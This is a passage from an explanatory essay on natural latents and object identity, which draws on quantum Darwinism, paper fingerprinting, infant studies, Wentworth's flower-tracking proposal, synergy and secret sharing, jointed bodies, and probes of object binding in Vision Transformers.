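Here i is the object's pointer state, such as its position, and pᵢ is the probability of that state. ρᵢ¹ and ρᵢ² are the states of the first and second fragments when the object is in state i. The product signs mean that the fragments are independent given i. ρᵢ¹ and ρⱼ¹ must also be perfectly distinguishable whenever i and j differ, and likewise for every other fragment.

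Suppose Alice measures the first fragment and gets X₁, while Bob measures the second and gets X₂. The product form makes X₁ and X₂ independent given i, so mediation holds. If both use the measurement that distinguishes the states, each result determines i, so redundancy holds with no error. The object's pointer state is then an exact natural latent over their results.

This correspondence is an inference from the two sets of definitions, and the physics papers don't discuss natural latents. Physicists have noted informally that both theories concern variables with redundant records in separate places. The philosophical paper *Quantum Darwinism Redundant Records of Emergence* connects such records with "screening off", which is close to mediation and occurs when knowing one variable makes another irrelevant to a prediction.

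The physicists group small parts for the same reason as Wentworth and Lorell. Horodecki and colleagues show that a single photon carries almost no information about the position of an illuminated sphere, so they divide the photons into large groups. As more light scatters, each group comes closer to containing enough information to tell the sphere's possible positions apart perfectly.

Observers can agree without both conditions holding. *Roads to objectivity* (Korbicz, 2020) shows that the fragments need not be independent given the object's state. Suppose Alice and Bob see the chair by the light of a flickering lamp. When the lamp brightens, both receive more photons, so their observations are correlated even given the chair's position, but they still agree on where the chair is. Position is then a redund but not a mediator, and the lamp's brightness needs the same treatment as the chair's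 temperature.

In *Strong Quantum Darwinism and Strong Independence is equivalent to Spectrum Broadcast Structure*, Le and Olaya-Castro (2018) prove that their "strong quantum Darwinism" is necessary and sufficient for objectivity. It requires that the correlation between the object and its environment be entirely classical and that measuring each fragment of the environment recover the object's full state. Adding independence between the fragments gives spectrum broadcast structure. Redundancy is therefore enough to explain why Alice and Bob agree about position.

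### Who decides what counts as a fragment?

Critics of quantum Darwinism argue that it assumes part of what it tries to explain. In *Comment on "Quantum Darwinism, Decoherence, and the Randomness of Quantum Jumps"*, Kastner (2014) objects that the theory starts with the world already divided into an object and separate pieces of environment, with no initial correlations between them. People choose this division because they can already identify things such as atoms and molecules. Without it, she argues, the quantum equations don't produce classical pointer states. In *Quantum Darwinism requires an extra-theoretical assumption of encoding redundancy*, Fields (2010) similarly argues that the redundancy has to come from outside the quantum formalism.

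There are partial replies. Horodecki and colleagues justify the size of their groups of photons by noting that an eye or other detector needs a minimum amount of light to respond. The exact size doesn't matter as long as it is a fixed share of the total. This justifies the size of the fragments but not the prior division into object and environment. Some researchers base that division on space. They define fragments as whatever occupies separate regions, and argue that location has a special role in physics regardless of who is looking. Another possible basis is the relative strength of the interactions, which Riedel, Zurek and Zwolak (2012), in *The Rise and Fall of Redundancy in Decoherence and Quantum Darwinism*, found to be important for distinguishing a system from its environment.

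Kastner's objection is serious for anyone who wants to derive the classical world from quantum mechanics alone. It matters less for explaining why Alice and Bob agree, because the theory of natural latents explicitly assumes that they divide the scene into the same observables. Given that division, the records explain their agreement.

### When the surroundings scramble the record

Decoherence doesn't always produce usable copies. Air molecules also bounce off a chair, but they soon collide with one another and scramble the information they picked up, so no accessible portion of the air reveals the chair's position. Riedel, Zurek and Zwolak found that redundancy develops only if this mixing is slower than decoherence. Even then, a system of many interacting parts eventually loses this redundancy as it settles into equilibrium.

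Light can also fail to produce copies of an object's position. If an object receives perfectly uniform light from every direction, as it would inside an oven at a single temperature, decoherence is as fast as possible but no copies form. The photons were already travelling in every direction, so scattering them leaves no detectable change in the pattern of light.

Ordinary lighting avoids both problems. Photons hardly interact with one another, and those that escape into open space keep their records indefinitely. Light from the sun or a lamp is also uneven, so Riedel and Zurek expect the rate of copying to be within roughly a factor of ten of the ideal. For environments in general, *Quantum Darwinism in non-ideal environments* (2009) finds that redundant information almost always accumulates, though sometimes more slowly. People can see a chair even though the air doesn't meet the conditions,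 because only the light they use has to meet them.

### The same light from either chair

Scattered light can also reveal a chair's shape and colour, but it can't reveal which of two identical chairs is there. If both chairs would scatter light the same way from the same place, any given pattern of photons is as likely with one chair as with the other. If the two chairs were equally likely beforehand, the identity variable still has 1 bit of uncertainty, even for someone who collects all the light.

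Korbicz notes that objectivity in this theory "concerns the state of the system and not the system itself". Fields (2010) argues in *Classical system boundaries cannot be determined within quantum Darwinism* that observers can't show that they are watching the same system unless they already assume where its boundary lies.

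## What shows that a later object is the same one as before?

When Alice comes back to a room and says "That's the chair I sat in yesterday", she means that it is the same chair, not just one that looks the same. She can't tell this just by looking at the chair if someone could have swapped it for an identical one overnight.

Two kinds of evidence could support her belief that it is the same chair. The chair may have lasting features that few other chairs share, such as a particular scratch on the seat. Or someone may have watched it all night and seen that an unbroken path through space connects the chair she sat in to the one she sees now. The difference matters for the theory of natural latents because an observer can see a lasting feature in a single look, but not a path.

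### Geometry over time

A rigid chair's pose is a natural latent over its parts at one moment. Wentworth and Lorell find another natural latent in the chair's geometry, this time over moments instead of parts. Let X₁ be the positions of all the chair's components on Monday, and X₂ their positions on Friday. Either day's positions are enough to calculate the distance between any two components, such as the top of the backrest and the left front foot. Moving or turning the chair doesn't change these distances, so they are the same on both days. They determine the chair's geometry, except that its mirror image has the same distances. The geometry is therefore redundant over the two days.

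For mediation, Wentworth and Lorell assume that the positions at "sufficiently separated times" are independent given the geometry. The times must be far enough apart because a chair that stood by the window a minute ago is probably still there, so its earlier position helps predict its current one even when its shape is known.

Wentworth and Lorell describe the general case with a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its present state. Suppose that over T steps, one component of the state almost certainly stays the same, while the rest changes until it no longer depends on its starting value. The lasting component should be an approximate natural latent between the first state and the state T steps later. They offer this as an intuitive example and don't calculate any errors, but a small case is easy to work out.

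Suppose a chair can stand in any of eight places, so specifying its place takes 3 bits. Each hour there is a 50% chance that someone moves it to a place picked at random from the eight. After one hour, the chair's old place gives 0.78 bits of information about its new one. After five hours it gives only 0.005 bits, so the chair's geometry alone is then an almost perfect mediator between the two times.

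Waiting longer doesn't always help, because the geometry can change too. If the chair has a 1 in 10,000 chance per hour of losing a leg, it will almost certainly keep its shape for five hours, but it has about a 58% chance of losing a leg within a year. Geometry is a natural latent only over gaps long enough for the chair to move about and short enough for it to stay intact.

Geometry still doesn't determine identity, because a factory replica would yield the same distances. A match is stronger evidence when fewer of the possible replacements would also match. If a fraction q of them have the same features, and the original is sure to match, a match multiplies the odds that this is the original by 1/q. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 10% chance of a swap. A match leaves her estimate unchanged if every replacement would match (q = 1), but lowers it to about 0.01% if only one in a thousand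 would.

### Fingerprints of blank paper

Even mass-produced objects, which seem the hardest to tell apart by their features, differ measurably when examined closely enough. Paper is the best-studied example. *Using light to fingerprint paper* (2017) describes how pulping, draining and pressing arrange the fibres of each sheet randomly.

Buchanan and colleagues (2005), in *Forgery*, reported that almost all paper documents, plastic cards and product packaging carry a unique pattern of microscopic surface imperfections. They scanned the surfaces with a focused laser and measured the light scattered at four angles. According to Scientific American, they calculated odds of less than 1 in 10⁷² that two sheets of paper would match by chance, and less than 1 in 10²⁰ for matte plastic cards.

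Clarkson, Weyrich and colleagues (2009), in *Fingerprinting Blank Paper Using Commodity Scanners*, did the same job with an ordinary flatbed scanner. Their method has four steps:

1. Scan the sheet four times, turning it by 90 degrees each time. The scanner's lamp shines at an angle, so a fibre that slopes towards the lamp in one scan slopes away from it in the opposite one.
2. Subtract opposite scans from each other, which leaves a map of the surface's slopes.
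3. Pick 100 small patches and compare each with 32 random patterns, recording a 1 if the slopes mostly agree with the pattern and a 0 if they mostly disagree. The result is a string of 3,200 bits.
4. Count how many bits differ between two such strings.

They scanned five sheets of copy paper five times each and repeated the calculation with 40 different choices of patches and patterns, which gave 12,000 comparisons. Two strings from the same sheet differed in 99 bits on average, or 3.1%, and never in more than 177. Strings from different sheets differed in half their bits on average, and never in fewer than 1,490. Any cut-off between 177 and 1,490 would have sorted all 12,000 comparisons correctly.

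The texture also survived rough treatment. The average difference from the original scan was 286 bits after the team scribbled on the sheets with a pen, 562 after they printed text over the test area, and 570 after they soaked the sheets for five minutes, dried them and ironed them flat. Different sheets still differed by about 1,600 bits.

Clarkson and colleagues put the chance of an error in a single comparison of undamaged sheets at 1 in 10¹⁴⁸, but this number is much less trustworthy than their other numbers. They obtained it by fitting a bell curve to each set of distances and finding where the curves cross, at 731 bits. That point is about 26 standard deviations from both averages, and no experiment of this size can show that the distances still follow the curves that far out. The five sheets also make only ten different pairs, however many times the computer compares them.

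The bits can identify a sheet even if they aren't fully independent. If they were, the distances between different sheets would have a standard deviation of 28 bits. The actual figure is 33, about what 2,300 independent bits would produce. Picking out one sheet among a trillion takes only 40 bits, so there would still be enough even if the estimate of 2,300 could be ten times too high.

Someone who holds a register of known sheets can therefore tell from any one scan which sheet is on the glass. The identity variable is then a redund over scans made on different days. This assumes that the register, which counts as background information, contains the right sheet and that nobody has made a duplicate. Clarkson and colleagues leave open whether a forger who has the original and knows which patches the scanner will check could make one.

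### Two identical balls

We can tell two objects apart by their paths even when their features don't distinguish them. Suppose two identical balls are 1 m apart and can move at up to 2 m/s. A camera photographs them at intervals, and we match each ball in a new photograph to the nearest position in the previous one.

Suppose two balls are 1 metre apart and neither can move faster than 2 metres per second. After t seconds, each ball is within 2t metres of its own old position and at least 1 − 2t metres from the other ball's. Matching each ball to the nearest old position is sure to be right if 2t is less than 1 − 2t, that is, if t is less than 0.25 seconds. After exactly 0.25 seconds, both balls could be at the midpoint, equally close to both old positions.

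The limit of 0.25 seconds applies only while the balls are at least 1 m apart. For a gap d and a top speed v, the interval between photographs must be shorter than d / 2v, so the camera must take them more often as the balls approach each other. At 30 photographs a second, nearest-position matching is reliable down to a gap of about 13 cm.

An observer could try to use each ball's speed and direction to tell which is which after a closer encounter, but this fails when two identical, perfectly elastic balls collide head-on. The balls exchange velocities, so photographs taken before and after the collision look just as they would if one ball had slipped past the other.

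Suppose the balls stay well apart and we want to know whether the ball now by the window started on the left or on the right. This identity variable has 1 bit of entropy. If the balls have been wandering for several minutes, the first and last photographs, even together, leave the whole bit uncertain, while the complete series leaves no uncertainty. We can therefore track the ball even though the snapshots do not encode its identity redundantly at all.

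Weak redundancy can hold, however. If the camera takes a photograph every 0.1 seconds, losing any one of them leaves a safe gap of 0.2 seconds, but losing two in a row leaves an unsafe gap of 0.3 seconds.

The usual remedy, grouping observables, restores strong redundancy only for an unusual choice of groups. The first half of the series doesn't show where the balls finished, and the second half doesn't show where they started. But if we assign alternate photographs to two groups, each has a photograph every 0.2 seconds, which is enough to follow the balls. This still doesn't restore mediation, because a ball can't move more than 20 cm between neighbouring photographs. Even if we already know which ball is which, we can predict the positions in one group very closely from those in the other.

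It makes more sense to divide the evidence by observer than by moment. If Alice and Bob each film the balls from start to finish, either film is enough to say where the ball by the window came from. Each film also shows both balls' paths, up to the precision of the camera. If the cameras' errors are independent, these paths are an approximate natural latent over the two films, and the answer to "which one?" follows from them. Alice and Bob can therefore be sure of agreeing about identity, but only if neither of them looks away at the wrong moment. (This analysis applies Wentworth and Lorell's conditions to a case they don't discuss.)

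### What infants use

Psychologists have tested which of the two kinds of evidence people rely on first. In *Infants' Metaphysics*, Xu and Carey (1996) used the fact that infants tend to look longer at an outcome they don't expect.

In their first experiment, 12 infants aged ten months watched a stage with two screens. A toy came out from behind the left screen and went back, and then an identical toy did the same at the right screen. Nothing crossed the gap between the screens. An adult infers that there are two toys. When the experimenter removed the screens, the infants looked for 9.3 seconds on average if there was one toy and 7.5 seconds if there were two. Before seeing the toys move, they had looked slightly longer at two objects than at one. They apparently concluded from the break in the path that there were two toys.

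The second experiment used one wide screen and two toys that looked completely different. A yellow duck came out on one side and went back, and then a white ball came out on the other side. An adult again infers two objects, this time from their features. The 16 infants who saw this looked for 7.3 seconds at one object and 10.3 seconds at two. Another 16 infants, who had seen no toys emerge, showed almost the same preference, looking for 8.3 and 11.7 seconds. The difference between a duck and a ball had no visible effect on how many objects the infants expected. A third group of 16 saw both toys side by side for a few seconds beforehand, and their preference for the two-object display changed.

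By 12 months, infants could also use features to succeed in this kind of test. Xu and Carey conclude that infants may start with a general concept of a physical object, tracking each object by its path, and later learn which features matter for each kind of thing. Features should take longer because the same change can mean different things for different kinds of objects. A plant that is bigger than it was last month may well be the same plant, while a change in size would show that a chair is a different one.

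A different method gave the same pattern. In Xu's *Infants' ability to use object kind information for object individuation*, infants saw a toy duck on top of a toy car, or a cup on top of a shoe. Ten-month-olds didn't treat the pile as two objects from the difference in kind alone, but they did if they had seen one item move independently of the other. Twelve-month-olds didn't need to see the movement.

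Despite these results, younger infants may notice and remember features. Lin et al. (2024) review experiments in which infants respond when a large ball passes behind a narrow screen and comes out small, or when a tall object becomes short behind a wide one. The same infants may still fail to use size or height to work out how many objects there are. Xu and Carey had warned that surprise could be ambiguous, since a baby may notice that the rabbit now looks like a ball without concluding that there are two things. An infant's brain can therefore hold information that would distinguish two objects without using it to do so.

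Cacchione, Schaub and Rakoczy (2013) note that adults, too, appear to track objects mainly by place and motion. But adults don't treat an unbroken path as enough to show that an object is still the same one. Xu and Carey give the example of a car in a crusher, where one can follow the material continuously, yet at some point the car is gone and only a lump of metal and plastic is left.

Adults don't always require an unbroken path to judge that an object is the same one as before. Rips and Hespos (2015), in *Divisions of the Physical World*, describe an experiment in which people read about a machine that copies every particle of a lion named Fred, destroys the originals and assembles the copies somewhere else. More than 90% of judgements were that the result was still Fred. The figure fell below 50% when some particles were copies of another animal's. Rips and Hespos think people look for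 the right causal connection between earlier and later stages of an object. On this view, paths and lasting features are both evidence of that connection.

### Pointing to a flower

A program that follows an object either has to do without these human judgements or needs someone to spell them out. In *Pointing to a Flower*, Wentworth (2020) asks how to write such a program. The example is a simulation of a garden that tracks every molecule. A user draws a boundary around one flower at the start. From then on, the program should be able to put a box around that flower, draw it without the background, or list its particles. This has to work even as the flower moves, grows, wilts and replaces most of its molecules, and even if other flowers look similar. If the flower has died and rotted away, the program may report an error.

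Wentworth lists six definitions that seem obvious and gives a counterexample to each:

| Proposed definition of the flower | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| The molecules inside the boundary at the start | A flower replaces most of its molecules |
| Whatever is inside the original boundary | The flower may move |
| Whatever looks like the original contents | The flower may bloom or wilt, and other flowers may look the same |
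| An instance of a recurring pattern in the data | There may be no other flowers |
| A dense region connected through space and time to the original | Someone may dunk the flower in a bucket of water |
| Cells with the original DNA, plus anything within a few microns of them | Expansion microscopy, which swells a specimen to show fine detail, can burst the cells |

The third definition relies on visible features, and the fifth relies on an unbroken path. Neither works on its own, even though the original boundary gives the program an exact starting point.

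### The boundary that needs the least information

Wentworth's own proposal divides the variables in the simulation into three groups. X contains everything inside the flower's boundary, Y contains things far away, and Z contains the noisy surroundings in between. Most details of X don't reach Y because the noise in Z destroys them. A summary f(X) holds the information that does reach Y, so it is a mediator between X and Y in the later theory's terms.

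The boundary extends through time as well as space, and we need to find one that follows the flower. Suppose, for illustration, that describing the flower's outward appearance takes 10,000 bits and describing the hidden arrangement of its cells takes another million. The arrangement changes little from hour to hour.

If the boundary follows the flower, things far away depend on its outward appearance, which affects the breeze, the insects and the image in a gardener's eye, but not on the arrangement of its cells. A summary of about 10,000 bits is enough.

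Now suppose the boundary stays where it is while someone carries the flower across the garden. At noon the flower is inside the boundary, and at one o'clock it is one of the things far away. The cells inside at noon predict the arrangement of the cells outside at one o'clock, so the summary has to include that arrangement too and grows to about 1,010,000 bits.

Wentworth therefore defines the flower by a boundary that locally minimizes the required information. A boundary that matches the user's at the start but later departs slightly from the flower requires a longer summary.

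This handles the counterexamples. Replacing the flower's molecules does no harm, because the new ones take up the old arrangement. Blooming changes the flower's appearance but keeps much of its internal structure. Water destroys fine detail leaving the flower at least as well as air does. Expansion microscopy preserves the structure, as it must to be useful. Once the flower has rotted, its earlier structure predicts almost nothing about what comes later, so the boundary can end there.

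Two flowers that look alike still count as different objects because their hidden structures differ, as do those of two blank sheets of paper. The proposal is thus closer to fingerprinting than to tracking an object's path, though nobody has to examine the structure. Wentworth points out that people keep track of flowers without knowing how their cells are arranged. They only have to believe that some lasting arrangement exists, for example that the veins branch today in much the same way as yesterday.

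The method would therefore also struggle to tell the two identical balls apart. If their internal structures were exactly alike, a boundary that jumped from one ball to the other would require little extra information, because the structure inside it would already match the other ball's. Only the path would distinguish them, and faraway observers can see much of the path anyway.

### Gaps in the proposal

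Wentworth raises several difficulties himself, including determinism. The argument relies on measuring information, which requires uncertainty. An observer who knew the exact state of every molecule would have no uncertainty, but it seems they should still be able to think about the flower. He suggests using cause and effect instead, so that the summary must contain whatever is needed to predict what would happen far away if someone intervened in the garden. This is plausible but "very hand-wavy", as he admits of a related step.

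Another difficulty is that microwaves or other signals might carry details of the flower's interior outwards. Wentworth would count those signals as part of the surroundings, because they normally lose their information as soon as they hit anything other than an instrument built to read them.

Odd boundaries are a more serious problem. A boundary that followed every particle that ever touched the flower might need a shorter summary than the flower's own boundary, because less would escape from it. Wentworth proposes adding the boundary's complexity to the total. That would rule out such cases, but he doesn't say how to measure complexity, and the choice of measure could affect which ordinary objects the method finds.

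The essay also contains no working implementation. Wentworth proposes a wave as a simpler test case, since its particles change as it moves, changes shape and passes other waves. Particular objects have remained a weak spot in the wider theory. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a later essay by someone learning the theory, criticizes the theory's examples as too loosely tied to the mathematics and lists a specific ball called Bluey and a specific dog called Fido among the cases still to work through.

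### A petal, half a flower and a cubic metre of air

One reader objected that a petal is also an object, so the program can't determine whether the user is pointing to the flower or to a petal. People can even refer to "this cubic metre of air".

Wentworth agreed about the petal. A boundary that follows one petal should also be a local minimum, and the user's original boundary determines which object they mean. The user doesn't have to draw it perfectly, because the program can move to the nearest minimum.

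He treats the north half of a flower differently. We can refer to it, but no minimum picks it out. The same is true of the cubic metre of air. If someone asks five minutes later where it is, nothing in the air favours any one of three answers: the same region of space, the same molecules wherever they have gone, or the region the wind would have carried it to.

People therefore have some choice among objects, but it is limited. Wentworth imagines a culture with a word for the north half of a flower, perhaps because that half gets more sun. The word would be useful because the north half would carry information about distant things that the south half would not.

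The distinction is less sharp than this suggests. Another comment gave the example of "the flower except for" one particular cell. Wentworth accepted that this object is strange but well defined, because a person could keep track of it. By that standard, the cells in the flower's north half are also a well-defined object, because someone could mark them and follow them wherever the flower turned. So being able to follow something over time is not enough to make its boundary natural.

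The reader also brought up the seat of a chair moulded from a single piece of plastic. Wentworth tentatively answered that we follow the seat by following the chair, since the seat has no natural boundary of its own. If the chair changed shape drastically, there might be no good way to say which part was now the seat.

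## How large must a part be to reveal the whole?

A gardener who finds a petal can often tell what kind of flower it came from. Nobody could tell from one of the petal's carbon atoms, because dogs and wooden chairs contain carbon atoms just like it. A part can be too small to reveal the concept, just as a single coin flip is too little to reveal the coin's bias.

A commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's less technical essay turned this into an objection. Suppose we number every atom in a dog. The state of atom 2,354 is consistent with a dog, a cat or an elephant, so no single atom reveals that the whole is a dog. The commenter also imagined a tiny machine with many arms, in which an engineer has placed every atom. One arm might be in the same position whether the machine is collecting material or travelling, so even a whole arm may not reveal what the machine is doing.

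Many ordinary concepts seem to depend on how parts fit together, so the objection matters for more than dogs and tiny machines. Wentworth replied that he and Lorell were still working on it.

### Information that only the combination holds

Synergy is information that parts hold jointly but not separately. The simplest example uses XOR, which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match.

Suppose the machine has two arms. Each is up or down with equal probability, independently of the other. The machine collects material when the arms match and travels when they differ. If S is the activity and X₁ and X₂ are the positions of the arms, then:

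I(S; X₁) = 0, I(S; X₂) = 0, but I(S; X₁, X₂) = 1 bit

Seeing one arm gives no information about the activity, although seeing both determines it exactly, so the activity fails redundancy as badly as a one-bit variable can. It also fails mediation because the arms are independent until the activity is known. Anyone who knows that the machine is travelling can work out the right arm's position from the left arm's. Knowing the activity therefore creates 1 bit of dependence between the arms, so even a constant would be a better latent.

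*Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1*, an essay on the same problem, calls synergy effectively the "opposite" of redundancy for this reason. It defines a synergistic variable as one that carries as much information as possible about a whole set of observables and none about any smaller subset.

Few everyday concepts are synergistic in such a strict sense, and one of the essay's own examples isn't. In that example, eight adjacent cells are always lit in a 100 by 100 grid, and the variable is the shape they make. One cell reveals almost nothing, since it is lit only about 0.08% of the time. But half the grid contains the entire shape nearly half the time, and someone who can see all but one cell can always work out the shape, because they know eight cells are lit. The shape is therefore weakly redundant, somewhere between the two extremes, as "dog" is.

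### The genome in each cell

A dog's genome is close to the opposite extreme from XOR. Nearly every cell with a nucleus carries the whole genome, about 2.4 billion letters of up to 2 bits each. Someone with a DNA sequencer and a library of known genomes can tell from either a skin cell or a liver cell alone that it came from a dog. The species is a redund over almost all of these cells, although each is a tiny part of the animal.

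Even a cell contains roughly 100 trillion atoms, but its size doesn't make it informative. A cubic millimetre of water in the dog's stomach has at least 100,000 times the volume of a typical cell and may reveal nothing about the species.

How large the part must be also depends on what you want to know. One cell can reveal a dog's species but not whether it is sitting or standing. A blurred outline may be enough to show the posture, even if the species is unclear.

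The arrangement of the sample also matters. In the commenter's example, a passage of 200 letters is often enough to guess a book's topic, but 200 letters from random places in the book show little more than which letters are common. For the machine, scattered samples work better. Three atoms from three different arms might be enough to determine what it is doing, while all the atoms of one arm might not. The required size of a part therefore can't be given as a fixed percentage of the atoms.

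### Two per cent of a dog

Wentworth agreed that strong redundancy is the wrong condition for most everyday concepts, because nobody can recognize a dog from one atom. Weak redundancy is too lenient, since a dog can lose far more than one atom and still be recognizable. He suggested an intermediate condition, such as people being able to recognize a dog from most random selections of 2% of its atoms. He thought this might imply that the atoms are approximately independent given "dog", with an error that shrinks as the percentage does.

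People could probably recognize a dog from a 2% sample of its atoms if each atom came with its location. A 20 kg dog has about 2 × 10²⁷ atoms, so the sample would contain about 4 × 10²⁵, and a few thousand would probably be enough to outline the animal.

Wentworth himself pointed out a problem with the rest of the proposal. XOR can hide information so that any 2% of the variables are enough to recover it, but any smaller number reveal nothing. He thought the variables would have to be enormous for this to work, so a reasonable limit on their size might save the proposal.

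One standard construction shows why he might think so. Suppose there are 1,000 variables and any 20 of them must reveal a secret bit. For every group of 20, we give 19 members a random bit each and choose the last member's bit so that the XOR of all 20 equals the secret. Any 20 variables then reveal the secret, while any 19 lack at least one bit from every group. But each variable belongs to about 7 × 10³⁹ groups and must store a bit for each.

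### A secret in a thousand shares

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method in 1979 that does the same job with about 10 bits per variable. For 1,000 shares and a threshold of 20, it works as follows:

1. Do all arithmetic modulo the prime number 1,009, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 1,009.
2. Choose a secret s from 0 to 1,008, and 19 random coefficients from the same range.
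3. Form the polynomial f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + a₁₉x¹⁹.
4. Hand out the values f(1), f(2), … f(1000) as the shares. Each takes log₂ 1,009, or just under 10, bits.

Two points determine a straight line and three determine a parabola. Similarly, 20 shares determine this polynomial, and its value at zero is the secret. With only 19 shares, exactly one polynomial fits the shares for each possible secret, so if all 1,009 secrets were equally likely beforehand, they remain equally likely.

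A limit on variable size would therefore have to be below about 10 bits to exclude this scheme. Such a limit is too strict for atoms, since specifying an atom's position in a dog takes far more than 10 bits.

Even one-bit variables can cause the problem, because Wentworth's condition requires only that *most* selections of 2% be enough. Suppose we toss ten coins, and the result of the first is the secret. Each of 1,000 observables records whether a known, randomly chosen subset of the coins contains an odd or even number of heads. Twenty observables (2%) reveal all ten coins about 99.9% of the time. Five reveal the secret only about 3% of the time. A single observable reveals nothing about the secret unless its subset is the first coin alone, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance.

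The main problem with Shamir's secret is that it isn't a mediator. Suppose Alice has 20 shares and Bob has a different 20. Both can recover the secret, so it is a redund over their two chunks. But each can also recover the whole polynomial and use it to calculate the other's shares. The chunks therefore have about 200 bits in common. The secret accounts for only 10 of them, so its mediation error is about 190 bits.

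The whole polynomial is an exact natural latent over the two chunks, because either chunk is enough to recover it and, once we know it, neither chunk gives any more information about the other. The secret is one fact about the polynomial.

The solution for the ten coins is also to take everything that a typical selection reveals as the latent. This doesn't prove Wentworth's conjecture in general, because some sets of observables have no natural latent. But it suggests what is wrong with the original example. Two separate selections of 2% of a dog's atoms both show its size, build and posture as well as its species. "Dog" leaves most of that shared information unexplained, so a natural latent over the two selections would have to describe this dog at this moment much more fully.

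### Building up in levels

The commenter who raised the objection proposed defining each abstraction over the one below it, not directly over atoms. On this view, a DNA molecule is a pattern over atoms, skin is a pattern over molecules, and a dog is a pattern over animal parts. Similarly, we can recover the position of a machine's arm from various samples of its atoms, and the machine's activity from the positions of its arms. The activity need not have any simple relationship to the atoms. The lower levels also give us a reason to divide the machine into arms instead of arbitrary blocks.

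A joint pattern can be redundant only over chunks that include a piece of every component it depends on. In the two-armed machine, the activity depends on the positions of both arms. If Alice sees the outer half of both arms and Bob sees the inner half of both, each can recover both positions, so they agree about the activity. If Alice sees only the left arm and Bob only the right, neither knows the activity, however many levels we define.

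The commenter admitted that the proposal "doesn't exactly work either". *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1* develops a version of it. Its procedure finds the information that each selection of observables shares, puts that information into a separate variable, and arranges these variables from general to specific. In a toy shop, the top variable would describe products in general, with toys below it, and toy cars and construction toys below that. A LEGO car would belong under both toy cars and construction toys.

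To include synergy, the essay adds the synergistic variables to the original observables and runs the same procedure. This counts some information twice. Two fair coins have 2 bits of entropy, but adding a variable for whether they match produces a 3-bit description. The essay suggests treating synergistic information as a fact about the type of system, separate from its current state, but says this idea may be confused.

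Another commenter proposed listing the groups of parts that are each enough to recover the latent. Strong and weak redundancy are both special cases of this. Such a list is flexible enough for everyday concepts. For "dog", it might include each cell with a nucleus and each clear view of the face. The theorem about Alice and Bob applies only if the list has at least two groups that don't overlap, one for each of them.

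### Bodies with joints

A person's hand is big enough to have a clear position and orientation, but it doesn't determine where the person's foot is. In a rigid chair, a fixed offset leads from each part to the whole. In a body, the offset changes whenever a joint bends:

T(foot) = T(pelvis) × hip × knee × ankle

To get from the pose of a hand to the pose of a foot, an observer has to go through the wrist, elbow, shoulder, spine, hip, knee and ankle. Each joint adds a term that combines the fixed length of a bone with the joint's current angle. We therefore need a tree of poses, with the pelvis at the root. The pose of each rigid segment is a natural latent over that segment's parts, just as a chair's pose is over the parts of the chair.

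Even one joint leaves a lot of uncertainty. Suppose Alice knows exactly where a person's thigh is. The lower leg is 40 cm long, and the knee is equally likely to be at any angle within a 140-degree range. The ankle could then be anywhere along an arc of about 98 cm, which leaves 6.6 bits of uncertainty about its position to the nearest centimetre.

Parts far from the pelvis still reveal roughly where the person is. Specifying the pelvis's position to the nearest centimetre on a floor 10 m square takes about 20 bits. If Alice sees a hand and the pelvis is equally likely to be anywhere within 1 m of it horizontally, about 15 bits of uncertainty remain, so the hand has supplied only about 5 bits.

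Mediation is also harder to satisfy. The pelvis's pose mediates between a hand and a foot only if the arms move independently of the legs. When a person walks, the left arm swings forward with the right leg, so the latent would also have to include the stage of the stride.

Hayden, Pacheco and Fisher, in *Nonparametric Object and Parts Modeling with Lie Group Dynamics*, use a simpler structure with two levels. The whole body has one pose, and each part has a usual place relative to the body but can drift around that place. They chose this structure because they consider a skeleton of joints "overly restrictive", while parts that float freely with simple linear motion wouldn't capture how a jointed body moves. Their program infers the number of parts from the motion of an unfamiliar object, without markers or a model of that kind of object. They applied it to recordings of a human, a marmoset,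 a hand and a spider.

They don't discuss natural latents, but their body pose is a good candidate. Their model assumes that the parts drift independently, so the body pose mediates between the parts' poses. How well one part reveals the body pose depends on how far the parts drift. If the drift is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10 cm, the body's position along any one direction, rounded to the nearest metre, has the same errors as the centimetre bins on the ten-metre track. These are about 0.26 bits for redundancy and 1.1 bits for mediation.

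### Bodies without a definite orientation

Even someone who could see every part of a flexible body might be unable to say exactly which way it is facing. Suppose a woman looks over her shoulder. If Alice judges the woman's direction from the hips and Bob judges it from the head, their answers might differ by 70 degrees. Neither is wrong, and more precise measurements won't bring their answers closer together.

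The physicist Frank Wilczek gives a general account of this problem. As Wilczek (2022), in *Gauge Symmetry in Shape Dynamics*, explains, a body that changes shape has no unambiguous change of position, because different parts move by different amounts. His solution is to choose a reference version of each shape, with a definite position and orientation. If s is the reference shape and R is the rotation that turns it into the actual body x, then:

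x = R s

Someone else could choose a different reference for each shape, turned by U(s). The reference shape becomes U(s)⁻¹ s and the rotation becomes R U(s). These changes cancel, so the body is in the same place under both conventions, even though its "orientation" is different.

If Alice and Bob know each other's conventions and the body's shape, they can convert between their answers, but orientation alone isn't enough. The body's shape is harder to recover than a chair's because it keeps changing and one part rarely reveals all of it.

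The ambiguity disappears when a body returns to an earlier shape. A falling cat can turn over by bending and twisting, even though it starts with no rotation and has nothing to push against. If it finishes in the same shape as it started, everyone gets the same answer for how far it has turned, because the convention's correction depends only on the shape and so cancels out.

We can sometimes base a convention on physics. Wilczek, for example, mentions using the axes that describe how the body's mass is distributed. But if the body changes shape so much that these axes swap order, we have to patch together different conventions.

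### Patches in a vision model

Researchers have recently tested whether a Vision Transformer's representation of a small part of an image reveals which object that part belongs to. A Vision Transformer is a neural network that divides an image into square patches and represents each patch by a list of numbers, called an embedding. Over many layers, it updates each embedding using information from the other patches.

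In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier, or probe, to predict from the embeddings of two image patches whether the patches belonged to the same object. They left the vision model itself unchanged. They used everyday scenes from the ADE20K dataset and divided each image into 1,369 patches. Most pairs of patches lie on different objects, so a probe that always predicted "different" would be right 72.6% of the time.

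The table compares four of the models. The last column is calculated from the accuracy and gives the most uncertainty that could remain about a pair once we know the probe's answer.

| Model | What its training involved | Accuracy | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | Matching different views of the same image | 90.2% | 0.46 bits |
| Supervised ViT-L | Predicting labels for images | 84.2% | 0.63 bits |
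| CLIP ViT-L | Matching images with captions | 82.9% | 0.66 bits |
| MAE ViT-L | Filling in hidden parts of images | 76.3% | 0.79 bits |
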